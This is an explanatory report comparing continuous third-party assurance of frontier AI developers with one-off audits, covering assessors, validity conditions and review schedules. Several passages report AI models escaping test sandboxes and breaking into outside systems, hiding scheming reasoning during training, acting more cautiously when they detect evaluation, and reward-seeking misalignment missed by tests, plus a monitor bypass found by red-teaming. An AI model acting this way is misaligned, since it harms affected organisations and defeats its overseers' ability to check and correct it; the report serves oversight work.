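# Continuous Third-Party Assurance of AI Developers, One-Off Audits and Maturity Models

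## What audits and assurance are, and who carries them out

In third-party assurance, an outside body examines an AI developer's systems and the processes that produce them, aiming to give other people justified confidence in its findings. Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Customers, insurers, investors and governments rely on these companies' claims about safety and security, but usually cannot check them because the evidence is held inside the company and takes expertise to interpret.

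The assurer is the outside person or organisation that examines the developer. A one-off audit describes a single moment or a short period, and the auditor has no duty to return. Continuous assurance is a standing arrangement that combines periodic reviews, automated monitoring, and extra reviews when something important changes. To track whether the developer is improving, an assurer can also use a maturity model, which describes levels for each of a set of areas of practice, so that an organisation can see where it stands and what the next level would be.

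### First, second and third parties

The terms first, second and third party come from product testing and certification. The first party is the organisation that makes the product being examined. A second party has an interest in the product as a buyer or user, and a third party is independent of both. An AI company that tests its own model before release acts as a first party, and a bank that tests the same model before paying for it acts as a second party.

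*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledged that first-party testers have better access to the relevant material and that internal methods were then more mature than external ones. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since a company may go easier on itself than an outsider would.

Being external does not by itself make an assessor independent. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would admit another department of the same company, which is too loose for a frontier developer whose departments all answer to one chief executive. Rival companies are a harder case, because they are outside the company but have a stake in the result.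 OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's promising developments. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

### What an assurer can examine

The narrowest audits examine only the model. An evaluator with "black-box" access sends it prompts and studies the outputs, while one with deeper access can also examine its intermediate reasoning or its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. An audit of a deployed system also covers the filters that block dangerous requests, the tools the model can use and the monitoring around it. An audit of the organisation is broader still, and examines who decides that a model is ready for release,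 what happens after someone reports an incident, and whether staff follow the written procedure when a deadline is close.

A conclusion about one of these objects does not carry over to the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk of a whole company from one part, such as a model tested in isolation. For example, if a developer lets its own staff use a version of a model with fewer safeguards, an evaluator would learn very little about that version from even thorough tests of the public product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together.

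Examining an organisation also takes different evidence, such as board minutes, approval emails, incident records and interviews. NTIA suggested that auditors check whether the company reviews its systems periodically, whether it fixes newly discovered risks, and whether someone inside the company who has real authority and did not work on the system reviews it. Documents alone may not answer such questions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily" and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none.

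### Two meanings of "audit"

An audit checks claims, systems or practices against set criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. What it can establish depends heavily on the criteria, which may be the company's own published policies, the law or the industry's best practice. If a company promises only to have thought about safety, the auditor has almost nothing to verify when checking it against that promise.

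Kim and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, borrow a distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. In their scheme, auditors examine an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find faults and breaches of norms or regulations. Assurers examine both the outcomes and the processes that led to them, throughout the system's life cycle, and work with the people responsible for the system to improve it. Kim and colleagues treat audits as one large element of assurance. They chose the word "assurance" partly because it suggests something proactive and possibly voluntary, whereas "audit" suggests compliance and punishment.

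The distinction is useful, but real work does not always fit it neatly. Financial auditors routinely examine a company's internal controls, which are processes. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their computer systems, look for faults and then help repair them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested frontier models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Like an audit, this testing examines the model's behaviour, but its timing and purpose are closer to those of assurance.

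Other authors use "audit" for the whole activity. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They want it to cover governance and culture, and to continue as systems change. Nearly all of this is "assurance" in the Carnegie Mellon vocabulary. The claim that audits are not enough could easily be true in one sense of "audit" and false in the other, so readers need to know which one an author means.

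Assessors have been wary of the word "audit". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote in a post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless count METR's later review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their levels. In 2026 the companies mostly use the word "evaluators".

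### What time a report covers, and how sure the auditor is

Accountants have firmer terms for the time an audit covers, which AI assessors often leave vague. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines the controls that a service company uses to protect its customers' data. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company had suitable controls in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

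A company might have a rule that departing employees lose their access within a day. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor reads the rule and confirms that a mechanism exists to carry it out. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor samples people who left during the period and checks when each account closed. The second test is much harder to pass by fixing problems just before the auditor arrives. Neither type covers what happens after the date or period in the report.

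Some leading AI developers already hire SOC 2 auditors, but these audits cover conventional security. Brundage and colleagues consider outside scrutiny of AI-specific problems, such as protecting model weights, far less developed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives a four-week assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March. For an AI assessment with a stated window to match a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the assessor would also have to sample how the safeguards operated on dates throughout that window.

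Accountants also distinguish engagements by how much confidence they provide. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for instance that the accounts give a fair picture. A limited assurance engagement involves less work, mainly questioning management and analysing the figures, and leads to a negative conclusion that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, and auditors have long struggled with a public that takes a clean opinion as a guarantee against fraud.

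Short AI evaluations tend to produce negative conclusions, which state that the evaluator found no evidence of a problem. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, illustrate the lowest level with a three-week evaluation that found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. The level of confidence is also separate from the time a report covers. An accountant gives reasonable assurance in both types of SOC 2 report, although a Type 1 report covers a single date and a Type 2 report covers a period.

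### Assurance levels and maturity levels

An assurance level rates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, given the auditor's access, time and methods. A maturity level rates how well developed an organisation's practice is in a given area. Kim and colleagues' framework, for example, includes a maturity matrix, a table that an assurer uses to compare a system with best practice. An audit can have a high assurance level and find a low maturity level, or the reverse.

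An assurer might spend a year inside one developer, reading the incident logs and interviewing the engineers, and conclude that the company improvises its response to every incident. That is a high level of assurance about a company with low maturity. At a second developer, the same assurer might have only a week and a well-written procedure to read. The practice looks mature, but the assurer can barely vouch for it. Someone who hears only that the first company underwent a "high-level" audit will probably misjudge which company handles incidents better.

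High assurance is easily confused with good safeguards because the published examples mostly report favourable findings. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that safeguards are very poor. They mostly use favourable examples because they reason that the auditor and company work together, and that the company may fix problems before the results are published.

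### Who assesses frontier developers

Small specialist organisations do much of the evaluation. METR studies what AI agents can do and whether they might escape their developers' control, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Apollo Research focuses on deception by models. Transluce, another nonprofit, emphasises access to models' internals. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and guessed that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing frontier AI safety.

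Government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute, which by the same account has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They have sometimes had deeper access than private evaluators, but governments publish relatively little about this work.

Accounting and certification firms have so far been most visible in conventional security work, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 information-security certification. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage says that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into AI safety. Brundage founded the institute AVERI to promote frontier audits, though it does not plan to conduct them itself. Consultancies and contractors have been the first to enter the field. Booz Allen evaluates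 AI systems for clients. Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each of those two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues described most of this activity at the end of 2025 as one-off assessments under confidential contracts that each evaluator negotiated separately. Evaluators usually had only black-box access, often for days and at most for a few weeks. Companies frequently updated their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back.

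The best-documented work has since gone deeper. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. According to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), the exercise still rested on negotiated agreements, and METR wrote a private report for each company alongside the public one. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise from August to October.

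In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators.

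Two METR publications from that autumn show that assessors' access and freedom to publish still vary. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's own report and worked under older terms that let the company veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much greater access. This time METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers had to take more of the reasoning on trust.

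Short tests probably still make up a large share of assessment, though outsiders cannot easily count them because the contracts are mostly private. Embedded work began at Anthropic only in the autumn of 2026. When the company announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The same day, more than 100 researchers and practitioners proposed minimum conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees and disclosure of the terms on which evaluators work.

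## The case for an ongoing relationship and the case for a single audit

The usual argument for continuous assurance is that AI systems change after an audit ends. Its supporters also say that auditors examine too little, that companies tidy up before an inspection, that outsiders need time to understand a company, and that much of the danger arises before a system is released. Some of these are arguments for a wider, earlier or unannounced audit, which a developer could undergo without an ongoing relationship with an auditor.

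### Change after the audit

After an audit, a developer can retrain its model, rewrite the software around it or loosen the safeguards, and customers can start using the system for something new. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

How quickly an audit's findings go out of date depends on what the auditor examined, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about internal audit, a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to its board, but its reasoning should apply to external auditors too. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the model's refusals. Findings about access control and monitoring last longer.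 Findings about who may approve a release last longest, because companies seldom change those arrangements, although rapid hiring can disrupt even them before the next annual audit.

An audit's conclusion can also go out of date when the developer has changed nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks they carried out with its model. By November, Gomez and colleagues recount, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. An auditor who judged the company's safeguards adequate that summer would have been thinking of attackers who left less of the work to AI.

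A change does not necessarily make an audit's conclusions false. Many updates are trivial, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should prompt a new review. The evidence that conclusions become outdated consists mostly of plausible mechanisms and single cases rather than measured rates. The case for rechecking how models behave is still hard to dispute, but a different assurer could do it each time.

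### Narrow checks and verdicts on whole companies

Abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges a whole company from one part of it, take four forms in Brundage and colleagues' account.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. A frontier developer runs many versions at once, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but never learn that the company has sent a customised model to a customer's own data centre.

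"Configuration drift" occurs when a company later runs a different set-up from the one the auditor tested. This can happen even if the model stays the same. If engineers connect it to a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day, the audit may no longer describe what the public is using.

Safety can also be "non-compositional", meaning that parts that are safe separately are unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but help carry it out inside an agent program that has it make a long chain of tool calls. Conversely, an auditor who finds alarming abilities in the bare model may overestimate the risk by giving too little weight to strong controls around the product.

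In a security problem called "boundary mismatch," a company may protect its public interface with rate limits and abuse monitoring but leave the stored model weights poorly guarded. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

Of the four mistakes, only configuration drift depends on the passage of time. An auditor can make the other three on the day of the audit, and will repeat them every month if they return to test the same chatbot. They can avoid these mistakes by examining more of the company.

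Some audits in other fields have covered too little. The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but staff had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Gomez and colleagues use the case to show why an auditor should not rely on governance documents alone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and more frequent audits of the same kind would not have widened it.

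### Preparing for a known date

A developer that knows when an auditor is coming can select the documents and coach its staff. For an ad hoc audit, the developer also has a say in whether the audit happens. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study of assessors who work inside developers with access like an employee's, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that companies may be more willing to invite auditors when they expect favorable findings.

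If a company repairs its access controls the week before an audit and keeps them repaired, the audit has done some good. The problem is improvements that last only as long as the visit. Regular visits do not prevent these, because a company with quarterly reviews can make temporary fixes before each one.

Unannounced inspections are a more direct answer, and they are already used in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene. At an AI developer they could be expensive, because the company would have to arrange supervision and system access at short notice and might need to pause a large training run. Charnock and colleagues also expect them to add little where the evidence is hard to manipulate in advance.

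A permanent presence also helps because few companies could keep up a false appearance for a year. But staff can adapt to it. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. An assurer based in the office may therefore learn less than its terms of access suggest.

### Learning how the company works

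In March 2026, months before Anthropic's standing arrangement with METR began, one METR employee spent three weeks at the company attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The employee found that changing one software setting removed the label, letting an agent's activity bypass the monitor. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

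That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request a fuller set of transcripts, which left them with roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse.

Charnock and colleagues use both cases to argue for embedded work, and the cases show how much an outsider has to learn. They are weaker evidence for a lasting relationship, because both engagements were short. The METR employee found the flaw within three weeks, thanks to direct access to the live system. An assurer who stays on would save time by not having to learn the same things again, and would already have the legal agreements and system access to start work quickly after an incident. But nobody has yet published a comparison of what a team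 finds in its first month and in its second year.

A better reason to return is to check on repairs. A one-off auditor can recommend a repair but will not see whether the company made it, or whether it still works after the company next redesigns the system. An assurer with an ongoing relationship can test the repair and retest it after the system changes.

A different assurer could also track repairs if it had the original report and enough of the evidence behind it, though confidentiality terms could make the handover awkward. The company's internal auditors could do it too. Gomez and colleagues think that in-house teams are well placed to track repairs because they work close to the systems, but that outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". The case for keeping the same outside assurer is strongest where a repair is hard to understand without knowing the original weakness,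 and where the public has reason to doubt the company's own account.

### Harm before release

Many outside tests of frontier models take place shortly before public release. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues this is now too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He thinks a capable, misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal testing.

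Events in the summer of 2026 support the case for an ongoing relationship. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because the test environments mistakenly had live internet access. A similar case at Meta became public in August. An auditor who arrived just before each model's release would have been too late to prevent these incidents.

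Some of the evidence may also disappear before release. Charnock and colleagues describe how signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, can increase during training and then become invisible as the model learns to hide its reasoning or phrase it innocently. Someone who tests only the finished model may find no trace. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. An assessor would need saved copies of the model from several stages of training to see this trend.

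These are reasons to audit earlier, but an earlier audit can still be a one-off. An auditor could schedule a single engagement during a training run, or test saved copies of the model afterwards. An auditor can also review earlier stages in retrospect. Kim and colleagues' toolkit includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, with interview questions to establish whether those people did their part. However, a frontier developer trains models and uses them internally throughout the year, so an assurer who wants to catch problems before they cause harm will in practice need close to permanent access.

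Access to the right systems matters as much as timing. METR's three weeks at Anthropic covered part of the company's agent monitoring, but the break-ins that Anthropic later disclosed came from its cybersecurity tests, so a permanent team with the same scope could have missed them too.

### What a single audit does better

A fixed engagement is easier to plan. The developer knows how long it must spare engineers and supervise visitors, and the evaluators know when they can take other work, so both may be more willing to agree to it. Frequent auditing brings a steady flow of interviews and document requests, often to the people who work on safety and security. Gomez and colleagues call the result "assurance fatigue". Short audits can still be expensive. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of computing credits on AI-assisted analysis for their six days at OpenAI.

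Assessors are scarce, so a permanent audit team at one developer leaves fewer for the others. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing roles. A shorter audit of every frontier developer might well protect the public better than a permanent team at the most cooperative one.

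Evaluators who spend less time inside a company also see fewer of its secrets. On site, they may overhear unrelated conversations, and employees may tell them things they have not told their managers. An assurer's files can create legal risks as well. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the incident. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them take on such risks. Brundage and colleagues raise the further risk that information could leak between companies that share an auditor.

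Charnock and colleagues answer part of this well. They argue that evaluators who work on company-managed devices inside the building can be safer than remote ones, whose internet access an intruder might steal. They add that evaluators who must wait before joining a competitor may in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly. But both points support working on site, and a developer could apply the same precautions to a three-week visit.

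A single audit also has a deadline, which obliges the auditor to reach a definite conclusion that a customer or board can act on. In an open-ended review, the auditor and the developer may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, and the work can continue after it has stopped being useful. However, an auditor with a deadline may drop an unexpected lead for lack of time. A standing assurer could provide much of the same clarity by publishing dated conclusions at fixed intervals.

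The two approaches are more evenly matched for comparing results. Readers can compare companies when several developers take the same test in the same month, and they can see whether one developer is improving when it takes the same test repeatedly. Private, separately negotiated contracts make both comparisons difficult, whether the audits are single or repeated.

Finally, an auditor who leaves after three weeks has less time to grow close to the client. That advantage is limited, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be gentle. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and so "have to stay on their good side".

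### The industry's position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a view closer to the case for single audits. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement but never replace a developer's internal safety work. Under this approach, developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and give them the minimum information necessary.

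The Frontier Model Forum sees three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning, test the model by methods of their own choosing, or add expertise that the company lacks, for example in biological weapons. The Forum considers outside help most valuable when a model is near a threshold of dangerous capability or when the developer is relying on a new kind of safeguard.

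Much of this is sensible. Internal teams know their systems better, and repeating every test would take a lot of time and computing power. The Forum also concedes that reviews of a developer's safety reasoning describe a point in time and may miss later changes, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. But if the developer decides what is "appropriate", it can choose a convenient time and scope, which is the selection problem that Charnock and colleagues describe.

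The position may also be out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page dates the report to 4 August 2025 and lists no later report on the subject. Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, which goes well beyond the minimum necessary.

### Old tests and false comfort

Frequent checks are of little use if the tests are poor. An automated test that misses a dangerous behaviour will keep missing it however often it runs, and a year of passes may reassure people more than a single pass. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence as a limitation of audits. It also lists "safety washing", in which a developer uses an audit to look safer than it is, and overfitting, in which a developer gets better at the audit without getting safer. Repetition probably makes overfitting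 worse, because the developer has more chances to learn how to score well.

Tests of frontier models become outdated quickly. By July 2026 many models scored so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. Harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building one responsibly would mean buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some testers were also getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had, often through a single connection shared with other testers.

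Models can also recognise a test or a tester. In September 2026 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko about an experiment in which his team gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to be an employee of an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly. Steinhardt said that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

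This is awkward for embedded evaluators, who may seem much like laboratory staff to a model. Chiodo suggests sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing a random sample of past conversations does not help anticipate new problems. The two views are compatible, since sampling can show how a model behaves in ordinary use while researchers design tests for dangers that have not yet appeared.

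Automated checks inside the companies have missed serious problems too. Anthropic studied a model, "Hacker-Opus", that had learned to pursue high scores in training for their own sake. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, even though the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Running the same tests more often would not have exposed the problem, but a different test did.

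A single audit relies on the same ageing tests and gives the assessor only one chance to notice that they have failed, so none of this favours it. An assurer who stays can study real incidents and write new tests from them, but this benefit depends on the contract. If the contract covers only running an agreed set of tests each month, those tests will become outdated even though the assurer is still there.

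### Which problems call for which remedy

Frequent checks are the right response to new models, drifting configurations and better attackers. Several assurers could share the checks or take turns. A company that hired a different assurer each quarter would still get most of the benefit.

There are fewer arguments for keeping the same assurer over a long period. They are that such an assurer would know the company's systems better, investigate incidents faster and have the patience to see repairs through. So far these arguments rest on reasoning, a couple of short pilots and the example of other industries. Charnock and colleagues think the pace of AI progress probably justifies continuous assessment already. They may be right, but pace alone is only a reason to assess often. The case for keeping the same assurer depends on whether the other arguments outweigh the risk that a long relationship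 makes the assurer less independent.

A single audit could address portfolio blindness, unsafe combinations of safe parts and neglected security boundaries if it were broad enough. A developer that let outsiders thoroughly examine its internal models, weight security and release decisions once would probably tell the public more than one that let them test its chatbot every week. Auditors need surprise visits to deal with staged good behaviour, and access before release to deal with harm during training. Weak tests need to be replaced regardless of who runs them or when.

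## How continuous assurance runs: schedules, triggers and monitoring

An assurer who works with a developer continuously has to decide what to check every day, what to leave for a yearly review, and what should make an earlier conclusion lapse. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each thing about as often as it changes. This leads to deep reviews at fixed intervals, shorter reviews after particular events, and automated monitoring in between.

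### The three rhythms

Once or twice a year, deep reviews cover matters that change slowly, such as governance, safety culture, incident response and the release gates that a model must pass before launch. The assurer examines these mainly by interviewing people, reading documents and following procedures from start to finish. Annual reviews are normal in other industries too. Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years.

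Some decisions are made and carried out long before the next annual review, so a training run, a release or a serious incident can trigger its own review. The assurer then checks whether the company applied the controls it had promised and made a reasonable decision about the risk. Gomez and colleagues describe possible triggers such as a new class of jailbreak or a release made without the required safety sign-off. They expect a rapid review to take six to eight weeks and to give only limited assurance.

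Software has to monitor whatever changes too fast for either kind of review. It can send test prompts through the customer API, log configuration changes and look for unusual patterns of use. It alerts the assurer when the AI system moves outside the limits on which the certificate depends. This requires a large initial investment, specialists to run it and someone to oversee the automated monitoring.

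Schedules, triggers and monitoring are most useful together. Suppose an engineer exempts one large customer from a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The monitoring software detects that test prompts sent through that customer's account now get answers, and alerts the assurer. The alert triggers a review, in which the assurer establishes how long the exemption has existed and which earlier conclusions depended on the filter being on for everyone. At the next half-yearly review, the assurer asks who may grant exemptions and why nobody stopped this one. Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor combine such evidence, even when subcontractors collect parts of it.

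The schedule starts from how quickly a matter changes, but Brundage and colleagues add that it should also reflect how much the matter affects the risk, how uncertain the assurer is about it and how much confidence the audit is supposed to give. The protection of model weights, for example, may change slowly, but a developer cannot undo a theft, so yearly checks would probably be too infrequent.

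The audit schedule can go out of date. Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess the risks behind their audit plan at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends doing so every quarter. Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often auditors reassess these risks from how often they audit each area. They would reserve full quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident.

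### Writing a validity condition and acting on it

A validity condition is a stated assumption on which an audit conclusion depends and whose failure withdraws the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which users reach the model. They also want clear criteria for the changes that call for a new review. For an imaginary model, a condition might read:

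> The finding that outside users cannot obtain working exploit code applies to version 4.1 on the public interface, with the cyber filter on for every account. It lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the developer retrains the model, weakens or bypasses the filter, or gives the model a tool for running code.

Each of the listed changes should leave a trace. Retrained weights have a different digital fingerprint, and a well-run company logs changes to its filters and tools. The 90-day limit covers changes outside the developer's control, such as new jailbreaks, and any that nobody thought to list. A vaguer condition, such as "unless the system changes materially", would be hard to enforce because AI auditors, unlike financial ones, have no agreed threshold for what is material.

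METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk came close to this form. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a set of detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. An assurer could turn such assumptions into validity conditions by stating who will check each one and what happens if it fails.

An assurer may learn that a condition has failed from the developer, from monitoring software, or later from an incident report or a conversation with an employee. Under what Brundage and colleagues call "live certification", the assurer keeps a current record of the assumptions and flags or downgrades the certificate as soon as one stops holding. After a review, the assurer can restore, narrow or withdraw its conclusion. If the developer gives warning of a planned change, the review can begin before launch, and there may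 be no gap in assurance.

When a conclusion lapses, the assurer no longer vouches for the system, but this does not mean the system is unsafe. Customers need to be told about the lapse because a report they saved earlier won't show it. A public page with the current status would help, provided the assurer controls it.

Suspending a certificate after every small update would teach readers to ignore suspensions, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. The assurer and developer could agree in advance which changes need only a log entry, which need a quick check and which suspend the conclusion at once. Aviation regulators already apply a version of this principle by requiring an organisation to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Frontier developers change their products far more often, though, and sometimes a model's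 behaviour shifts too gradually for anyone to say when it changed.

### How long a conclusion stays current: an illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the timing of assurance matters. Suppose that six material changes a year arrive at random, and that each one invalidates the last conclusion. Six is a reasonable figure, since Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and releases are only one kind of change.

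Consider scheduled reviews first. If changes arrive at a rate of r a year, the chance that none has arrived t years after a review is e^(-rt). Averaging this over the T years between reviews gives the share of the time for which the conclusion is current:

(1 - e^(-rT)) / (rT)

With six changes a year, the share is about 17 per cent for annual reviews, 52 per cent for quarterly reviews and 79 per cent for monthly reviews.

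Now suppose that each change triggers a two-week review, which also covers any further changes made in that time. With six changes a year (r = 6), a conclusion lasts two months on average before a change voids it, so it is current for 1/(1 + r/26) of the time, or about 81 per cent. The assurer carries out about five reviews a year, fewer than half as many as on the monthly schedule, and the conclusion is current for slightly more of the time.

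That result depends on the developer reporting every change. If it reports only a share p of them, an unreported change invalidates the conclusion without triggering a review, and nobody notices until the next reported change triggers one. Assuming that review finds every unreported change, the conclusion is current for p/(1 + pr/26) of the time.

| Arrangement | Reviews a year | Share of the time the conclusion is current |
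|---|---|---|
| Annual reviews | 1 | 17% |
| Quarterly reviews | 4 | 52% |
| Monthly reviews | 12 | 79% |
| Review after each change, all changes reported | about 5 | 81% |
| Review after each change, 80% reported | about 4 | 68% |
| Review after each change, 50% reported | fewer than 3 | 45% |

Developers have an incentive to under-report changes, because a company that reports only half of them roughly halves the number of reviews it undergoes. If it reports fewer than about six in ten changes, quarterly reviews would keep the conclusion current for longer than reviews triggered by reported changes.

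When the developer reports a change, the assurer can flag the certificate during the review to warn readers, but after an unreported change the certificate still looks valid. In this model, the probability that an unflagged certificate is accurate equals p. If the developer reports half of its changes, a certificate with no warning on the status page is accurate only half the time.

Inspections that do not depend on the developer's reports can partly make up for unreported changes. Suppose the developer reports half its changes, and the assurer adds randomly timed two-week inspections, four a year on average. An unreported change then goes unnoticed for about seven weeks on average instead of four months, and the assurer's conclusion is current about 60 per cent of the time instead of 45. This is a good reason to keep some scheduled or surprise reviews even where a contract obliges the developer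 to report everything.

Slow reviews would also reduce the share. Even with perfect reporting, it would fall from 81 per cent to between 52 and 59 per cent if each review took the six to eight weeks that Gomez and colleagues expect of a rapid internal review. That is little or no better than the quarterly schedule, although the comparison favours scheduled reviews because it assumes they are instantaneous.

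The assumption that every change voids the whole conclusion is too strict for most audits. A new model, for example, gives little reason to doubt that the board still receives incident reports. If governance arrangements change only once every two years, an annual review keeps conclusions about them current 79 per cent of the time. Monthly reviews achieve the same figure for something that changes six times a year. Changes may also cluster around releases, which would improve these figures because the later changes in a cluster would affect conclusions that had already lapsed.

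### Automated checks against a threshold: the ETSI specification

In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), a detailed scheme for the automated part of this work. It describes how an organisation can turn a broad requirement into a measurement that software repeats.

The organisation first collects the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to a system into one "conformity specification". It then breaks these down into qualities such as privacy or robustness, and identifies the risks to each. For every risk, it writes a measurable requirement, chooses a metric and a threshold, and decides how often to measure. This step, which ETSI calls "operationalization", produces a human-readable file that also configures the monitoring software.

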